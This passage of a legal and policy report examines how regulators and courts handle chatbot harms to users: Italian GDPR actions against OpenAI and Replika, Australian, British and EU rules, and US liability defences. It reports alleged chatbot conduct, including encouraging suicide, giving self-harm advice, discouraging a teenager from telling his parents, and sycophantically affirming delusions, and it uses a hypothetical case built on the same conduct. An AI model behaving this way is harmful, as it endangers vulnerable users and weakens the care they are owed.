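4. It had therefore failed to take the measures that the GDPR requires to make processing lawful and to protect users by design.

The Garante accepted that Europe had no common standard for age verification and was still debating the subject, but held that this did not excuse having no check at all. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that users could object to the use of their chats for training, because that choice came after sign-up. It found no breach of the GDPR's separate rule on children's consent, since OpenAI relied on a contract rather than consent.

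During the inquiry, the Garante warned that children might receive replies unsuited to their development. But it based its finding on OpenAI's terms and sign-up process, and didn't have to show that ChatGPT had given any child a harmful reply.

### What the court did with the fine

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which would put that revenue at a little over €750,000, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

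The court ruled only on jurisdiction. If a company handles data across borders and has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's regulator normally takes the lead. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the alleged violations and more than eight months before the Garante imposed the fine.

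The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing violations. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. Under that opinion, if the lead authority changes before a final decision, the case passes to the new one.

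The judge therefore did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about age checks. The judgment doesn't support the claim in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, more accurately calls the ruling a procedural defeat for the Garante with the practical consequences of a defeat on the merits. The Garante's finding on age checks no longer has legal force, although no court has rejected its reasoning. No Irish decision on the same question seems to be public.

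The temporary block had more practical effect than the fine. It led OpenAI to add an age question within weeks, whereas the fine took another 18 months and a court overturned it.

### Italy's decision on Replika

In February 2023, the Garante blocked Replika, a companion chatbot that users could set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In June, the Garante agreed to let the service return on conditions, but it continued its investigation. It later fined the US developer, Luka, €5 million, according to its May 2025 press release, *AI*.

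Luka said Replika was only for adults, so the reasoning on age checks differed from that in the ChatGPT case. Luka asked for a name, an email address and a gender at sign-up, and didn't block users who later said they were minors. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) concludes that Luka collected children's data it didn't need for an adult service, which broke the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and safeguards.

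The Garante considered the risk to children particularly high because conversations with Replika were sensitive. It cited foreign media reports of documented self-harm cases associated with the chatbot to support its allegations, but did not investigate whether Replika had caused them.

After the block, Luka introduced an age check and a 24-hour waiting period to stop a rejected child from immediately entering a different date of birth. The Garante tested these measures and found three flaws:

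- A child could avoid the wait by using private browsing and another email address.
- A child who had signed up with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using Replika.
- The software asked users to reconfirm their age only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18.

The third flaw resembles one the Youth AI Safety Institute found in ChatGPT in 2026, when testers who said they were 13 stayed in the adult version. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the problems.

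The Garante's notice lists a court challenge to the decision as pending, and no ruling seems to be public. The ChatGPT judgment could help Luka, which told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. If the court accepts that claim, it may conclude that the Dutch regulator should have handled the case.

### Australia

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, can issue notices requiring online services to explain how they protect users. In October 2025 she issued notices to the providers of four companion chatbots: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Companies that don't comply risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety.

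Her March 2026 report found that most of the services relied on users to state their own age and that many lacked effective protection against sexually explicit content, according to CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* reports that Character.AI told the regulator it had made or planned several changes, including age checks, limits on open-ended chat and software that analyses the sentiment of conversations. These findings cover only companion chatbots.

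General-purpose chatbots come under six codes on age-restricted material. Industry drafted the codes, and eSafety registered them, which made them enforceable. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* cites allegations that companion chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. The rules on chatbots have applied since March 9, 2026. eSafety says a companion chatbot must either be unable to generate material such as sexually explicit content or check users' ages, and it must provide crisis and mental-health information.

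Lower-risk products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot don't have to verify users' ages, according to AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids*. They may still have to limit their responses, since Digital Watch's *Australia introduces strict online child safety rules covering AI chatbots* describes a duty on chatbots to prevent sexually explicit or self-harm-related conversations with minors.

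Exempting ChatGPT from age checks is reasonable if it reliably refuses to produce restricted material. But the codes are poorly suited to addressing delusions and dependence, because a reply that affirms a teenager's delusion or says the chatbot has missed them may contain nothing the codes restrict. According to an eSafety fact sheet (2026), the requirements focus on images and videos but also cover other material, including AI-generated material.

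eSafety plans to take enforcement action where non-compliance is "systemic", according to its *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, so one dangerous conversation would probably not be enough to prompt it. A company that disobeys a direction to comply with a code can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. No such penalty against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot seems to be public.

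### Britain

Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament designed mainly for social media, search engines and pornography sites. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom said the Act applies to a chatbot if users can share its output, or chatbots they have created, with other users. The Act also applies if the chatbot searches several websites or databases, or if it generates pornography.

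The Act probably covers at least part of ChatGPT, because ChatGPT can search the web and users can share customised versions of it. It is much less clear that the Act covers a private conversation in which ChatGPT replies without searching the web. Most of the conversations in the lawsuits against OpenAI appear to be of this kind.

Where the Act does apply, companies must assess the risks of illegal material and, if children are likely to use the service, of material harmful to them. The duties to protect children have been in force since July 2025. They cover content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or gives instructions for them. Social media services must prevent children from encountering it, while search services must minimise the risk that they do. Ofcom can demand information and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

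Ofcom's enforcement involving chatbots has mainly concerned sexual material. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexual images that people had made with Grok, and another into age checks at Novi, which runs a companion chatbot. Ofcom said at the time that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images because the Act's coverage of chatbots is limited.

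The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help with replies that encourage suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, but it would do little about delusions or dependence, since agreeing with someone's false belief or being excessively friendly is generally legal. Ofcom does not appear to have made any finding about how a general-purpose chatbot affects users' mental health.

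### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models directly, and three parts of it could apply to psychological harm.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the harm can be psychological, and under the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. It is less clear whether ordinary sycophancy is "purposefully manipulative". A regulator would have a much stronger case if internal documents showed that a developer had kept a feature because it made lonely users dependent.

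**Rules for the most capable models.** EU rules require developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Harm to public health can count as a systemic risk, but only if it is large in scale. Many separate cases of delusion might qualify if they added up to a public-health problem, but the Commission would face the same difficulty of proof as a state alleging a public nuisance. The EU's voluntary code of practice also requires developers to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which it defines as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. That definition fits election interference better than one user's delusional spiral.

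**Disclosure.** Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Disclosure would probably not have helped most people in the delusional spirals described earlier, because they knew they were using a chatbot, even if some came to believe it was conscious.

The Digital Services Act addresses mental health more explicitly, but it covers online intermediaries such as platforms and search engines. The largest, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must also commission independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission then began considering whether to designate it as a very large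 search engine.

Designation could give outsiders some of the data they now lack. But the Commission would have to decide how far a search engine's duties extend to conversations that involve no search. If it interpreted those duties narrowly, they would exclude much of what people confide in ChatGPT.

The closest use of these provisions so far is the Commission's investigation of X, which it opened under the Digital Services Act in January 2026. The case mainly concerns sexual images, but the Commission is also examining whether X assessed the risks that Grok posed to people's mental well-being. The Commission could bring the case because X was already a designated platform. Neither EU law seems to have led to a finding about suicide, delusions or dependence linked to a general-purpose chatbot.

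### What each kind of law leads officials to examine

Suppose a 14-year-old tells ChatGPT her age, then discusses suicidal thoughts with it for a month. ChatGPT refers her to crisis services several times but also discourages her from telling her parents.

A data-protection authority would ask whether OpenAI had checked her age, what legal basis it had for storing what she confided, and how it had explained this to her. The authority would need account records and privacy policies, and it could find a violation even if every reply had been sensible.

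An online-safety regulator would examine OpenAI's risk assessment, its age checks and the chatbot's replies. It could act on encouragement of self-harm, but would find it harder to act on the advice not to tell her parents, which might endanger her without falling into any category of restricted content.

A consumer protection agency such as the FTC would compare OpenAI's assurances to parents with the company's test results and internal messages. If OpenAI had disclosed that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, a deception case might fail, though the agency could still argue that releasing the product with that weakness was unfair. Officials enforcing the AI Act's rules on models would be more interested in evaluations and incident reports covering many users than in one user's chat.

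None of these inquiries would necessarily show whether ChatGPT worsened her condition. A privacy fine, or its annulment, is therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot harms users psychologically.

| Regulator | Legal power | Question | Evidence | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2025 study | Section 6(b) orders | How do seven companies limit harm to minors? | Written answers on testing, engagement, age limits and data | None public | None public |
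| FTC, 2026 investigation | Civil investigative demands | Did OpenAI or Anthropic break consumer protection law? | Documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, plus testimony | None public | No case announced |
| Garante, ChatGPT | GDPR | Did OpenAI use data lawfully and check ages? | Terms, privacy policies and written answers | Several breaches, annulled on jurisdiction | One-month block; €15 million fine annulled |
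| Garante, Replika | GDPR | Did Luka use data lawfully and keep minors out? | Policies, written answers and technical tests | Several breaches, under challenge | Block, €5 million fine and order to fix flaws |
| eSafety | Transparency notices and industry codes | How do services protect children? | Companies' answers about safeguards | Most of four companion services relied on stated age | Some improved age checks |
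| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Do covered services control illegal and harmful content? | Risk assessments, age checks and other information | None on mental-health harm from general-purpose chatbots | None for that harm |
| European Commission | AI Act and Digital Services Act | Do providers control manipulation and systemic risks? | Model evaluations, incident reports, risk assessments and audits | None on mental-health harm from general-purpose chatbots | None for that harm |

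## Causation, free speech and immunity as defences

A privacy regulator can fine a company without deciding whether its chatbot hurt anyone, but a family suing over a death must prove that it did. Chatbot developers have answered such suits by arguing that the user was already in crisis or broke the terms of use, that a chatbot's output is protected speech, and that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. They may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. No court seems to have ruled on any of these defences after a trial over a general-purpose chatbot's effect on someone's mental health.

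### The user was already in crisis

OpenAI mainly disputes causation in the Raine case. It wrote that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, and pointed to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

An existing illness doesn't defeat a claim by itself, because California generally requires only that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death. Someone who carelessly injures a fragile person is also still liable even if a stronger person would have survived.

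Causation is harder to prove for suicide than for most injuries, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to the pastors. The families can reply that OpenAI, unlike the pastors, designed a product and had software that scored users' messages for risk.

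Some families also rely on criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counted four of the first eight cases as alleging a breach of California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of those four also alleges manslaughter. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can presume that someone who broke a safety law was careless. To show that the ban was broken, the families would have to prove that the aid or encouragement was deliberate. Because the court would presume only carelessness, they would also have to prove that the carelessness caused the death.

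Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The first argument would be much weaker if OpenAI's software had flagged his conversations.

After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, his estate sued OpenAI in federal court and the executor of his mother's estate sued in state court. OpenAI argued that the two cases were too similar for both to continue. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case proceed because he doubted that the state case would resolve it, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Whether ChatGPT caused the killing is a separate question from whether it caused the suicide, so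 the same chat logs could lead to liability for one death and not the other. Seeborg did not rule on either question.

### The user broke the terms of use

OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, the company blamed the harm at least partly on Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. It also cited a clause in its terms that limits its liability.

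Taken literally, this defence would make suicidal users responsible when safeguards meant to protect them fail. Manufacturers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to suicidal people and has estimated how many write to it each week, so the company can hardly argue that such use is unforeseeable.

OpenAI has a better argument if Adam gave false reasons for his questions in order to get past its warnings. A jury could treat that as shared fault, and the effect would depend on the state. California reduces the damages by the user's share of the blame, however large. Since 2023 Florida has barred most negligence claims by anyone more than half at fault, and a few states bar negligence claims by anyone with any share of the fault.

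The liability clause is a weaker defence against a teenager's family, because minors can usually cancel their contracts. Even for adults, California doesn't let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud or gross negligence.

OpenAI has won one case in which it relied on its warnings. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of financial misconduct. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the output was false and that its terms warned users about errors, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. The case is a poor guide to the suits over delusions, because a general warning about errors may be enough for a sceptical journalist but would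 probably do little for someone who has come to trust the chatbot over their family.

### The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most influential ruling so far came in a federal lawsuit over the companion chatbot Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google.

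The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. On May 21, 2025, assuming for that ruling that Garcia's allegations were true, Conway allowed most of the claims to continue:

- She treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.
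- She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports.
- She let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly helped to integrate its models into the app, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025).
- She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

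Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death. She also left open whether the app's output was speech.

She never had to, because the case settled without a trial or appeal on these questions. Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk* describes the reported settlement as part of a package that also resolved suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. Other courts can find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but none has to follow it.

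### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, and courts apply it to private lawsuits too. Character Technologies compared its chatbots' output to music and games. Conway objected that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

Free-speech advocates think Conway should have examined the question further. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory". AEI, a think tank, published an argument that chatbot output is speech and that a contrary ruling would discourage developers from building such tools. Both sides have good arguments. A developer makes expressive choices when it trains a model to be warm or blunt, and people have a right to receive information whoever or whatever produced it. Conway accepted that Character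 Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the output. But nobody at the company writes a particular reply, reads it beforehand or intends its message.

Even if courts decide that chatbot output is speech, the families could still win. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for a young man's suicide. But that song was released to the general public, while a chatbot responds to one person, who may have just told it that they want to die. Minnesota's Supreme Court drew another distinction in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the case of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it.

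If other courts followed that distinction, the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam technical advice would be stronger than a claim about depressing ideas. This could be a problem for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose conversations were allegedly philosophical. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A suit over those ideas would resemble the suit over the song. The family's lawyers would probably do better to argue that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to detect when a child is becoming hopeless.

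### Whether section 230 gives immunity

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can usually sue the author but not Facebook.

Whether section 230 protects a chatbot's developer depends on who provided the reply. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that section 230 doesn't apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". A developer could argue that the model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt, but this seems weak because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. The defence might work better if ChatGPT searched the web and quoted a page word for word.

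Section 230 also has limits even when the content comes from other people. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed negligence claims over the design of social media apps to proceed despite section 230 and First Amendment defences, according to JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms' effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023). No court seems to have ruled on section 230 in a case about a chatbot's role in a suicide or delusion, but section 230 looks like the least promising of the main defences.

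### Whether a chatbot is a product or a service

If a chatbot is a product, a family can win by proving that its design was defective, even if the company was careful. If it is a service, the family generally has to prove that the company was careless. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

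Courts may not need to decide whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a trend towards asking whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning or a safety mechanism. This approach favours claims about ChatGPT's memory or crisis detection over claims about a single harmful sentence.

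The families still have to show a defect, which they can do in two ways under California law. They can prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, which may be difficult when people disagree about what to expect from a chatbot. Or they can prove that its design caused the injury, and the company must then show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Evidence of a feasible alternative design helps with the second approach. The Raines allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

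If OpenAI won this argument, it would defeat the product liability claims but not the negligence claims. The argument therefore matters less than the dispute over causation, which affects both.

### The coordinated California cases

The first appellate decisions on many of these questions may come from Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which groups suits against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco. Lawyers for seven plaintiffs requested the coordination in November 2025. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it.

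Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, which lists 12 cases. He paused all 12 until a trial judge took over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Defendants usually raise free speech or section 230 before trial through such challenges, so the bar helps explain why the California court was slow to reach those defences.

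By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the proceeding. He appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to work together (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). MLex lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. In October, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, including the Habib case, which the group expects to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). As of early December, neither a ruling on OpenAI's legal challenges nor a trial date appears to be public.

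Coordinating the cases helps with the questions they share. The plaintiffs who requested coordination blame much the same features, including memory, sycophancy, human-like mannerisms and constant availability, so they can use the same internal documents and question the same engineers. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product could apply to every case.

Causation differs in each case. Some plaintiffs lost a relative to suicide, while others, such as Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing over harm to themselves. Proof that OpenAI knew sycophancy was dangerous might help all of them, but it wouldn't show what sycophancy did to any one user.

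### One death, two claims

A state's deception claim can avoid most of these difficulties, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer's website promises that "parents are always alerted if their child is in danger", but its own tests show that the alerts fail in 30% of serious cases. A father reads the promise and links his account to his 17-year-old son's. The son, who has been depressed for two years, discusses suicide with the chatbot for six weeks. It gives him a hotline number eight times but also advises him not to tell his father. The company's software flags five of his messages but sends no alert, and he dies by suicide.

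The father sues for wrongful death, and the state attorney general sues for deception.

| Issue | Father's wrongful-death claim | State's deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct in dispute | The chatbot's replies and the missing alert | The promise on the website |
| Connection to the death | Essential | Not needed |
| The son's depression | Could weaken the case on causation | Irrelevant |
| His breach of the terms of use | Could reduce the damages | Irrelevant |
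| Free speech and section 230 | Disputed | Weak defences, because the company wrote the promise to promote its product |
| Likely remedy | Damages for the family | Penalties and an order to correct the promise |

To win, the father must persuade a jury that his son would probably have lived if the company had acted properly, or at least that its failure was a substantial factor in the death. The lack of an alert may be his best evidence, since he can testify that he was at home every evening and would have taken his son to hospital. The company will reply that he already knew about his son's depression, and that an alert might have arrived too late.

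The state's case depends only on whether the promise was deceptive, so the state could win even if the son had survived. If the website had instead said clearly that alerts often fail, the state would probably lose, but the father's claim would be largely unchanged. A win for the state would therefore not establish that the chatbot contributed to the death.

State deception laws differ in what must be proved. Idaho's attorney general, unlike New York's, must show that the company knew or should have known that it was deceiving people. In Arizona, a case based on an omission requires proof that the company intended people to rely on that omission. A state seeking refunds or damages rather than penalties may also have to show that the deception caused consumers a loss.

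Some claims by states also raise the question of causation. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI for deception, negligence and defective design, and on the last two counts Florida will face many of the same defences as a family that sued.

### What science can prove about one person

Lawyers in such cases distinguish general causation, which is whether something can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's harm. Studies of many people mostly address general causation.

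Suppose a large study found 130 suicides in a group of heavy chatbot users, where researchers would otherwise have expected 100. If the study had ruled out other explanations, it would be strong evidence that chatbots can contribute to suicide. But only 30 of the 130 deaths would be in excess of the expected number, so the chance that a randomly chosen death was one of them would be 23%. In general:

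chance that the exposure accounts for a case = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

The relative risk here is 1.3. It would have to exceed 2 for the chance of causation to pass 50%, the usual standard of proof in a civil case. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning under California law when it rejected claims that the drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The formula can understate causation because it doesn't count people who died earlier than they otherwise would have. It also gives only an average, and evidence about a particular person can put their probability far above or below it.

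No study has measured the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users. Existing research can still help a jury understand how a chatbot might contribute to a death. For example, an expert could explain Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals, although the model doesn't show what happened to a particular user.

Chat logs are much more direct evidence of causation because they record events in order. They can show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a plan, whether the chatbot discouraged him when he was considering telling someone, and what he wrote next. Clinicians can combine the logs with medical records and interviews with relatives to reconstruct his state of mind.

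A user's phone may hold the conversations, but the developer has other evidence the family can't see, such as the detector's scores, the model version and the instructions the model was following. *AI Product Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, notes that the Raine complaint emphasises whether signals from OpenAI's monitoring should have changed how ChatGPT behaved. That question can't be fully answered without the company's records.

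Courts can quickly order developers to hand over chat logs. In April 2026, little more than a week after a woman sued, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

Internal tests can be evidence of what the company knew and could have done differently. If a test before release showed that the model discouraged users from confiding in their families, the company would struggle to call the same behaviour unforeseeable. Experts could also run the user's conversation through a safer version that was available at the time, much as Moore and colleagues did with newer models in DelusionEval. That could show that a different design would have produced a better reply. The jury would still have to infer from other evidence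 about the user's life whether he would have acted on that reply.
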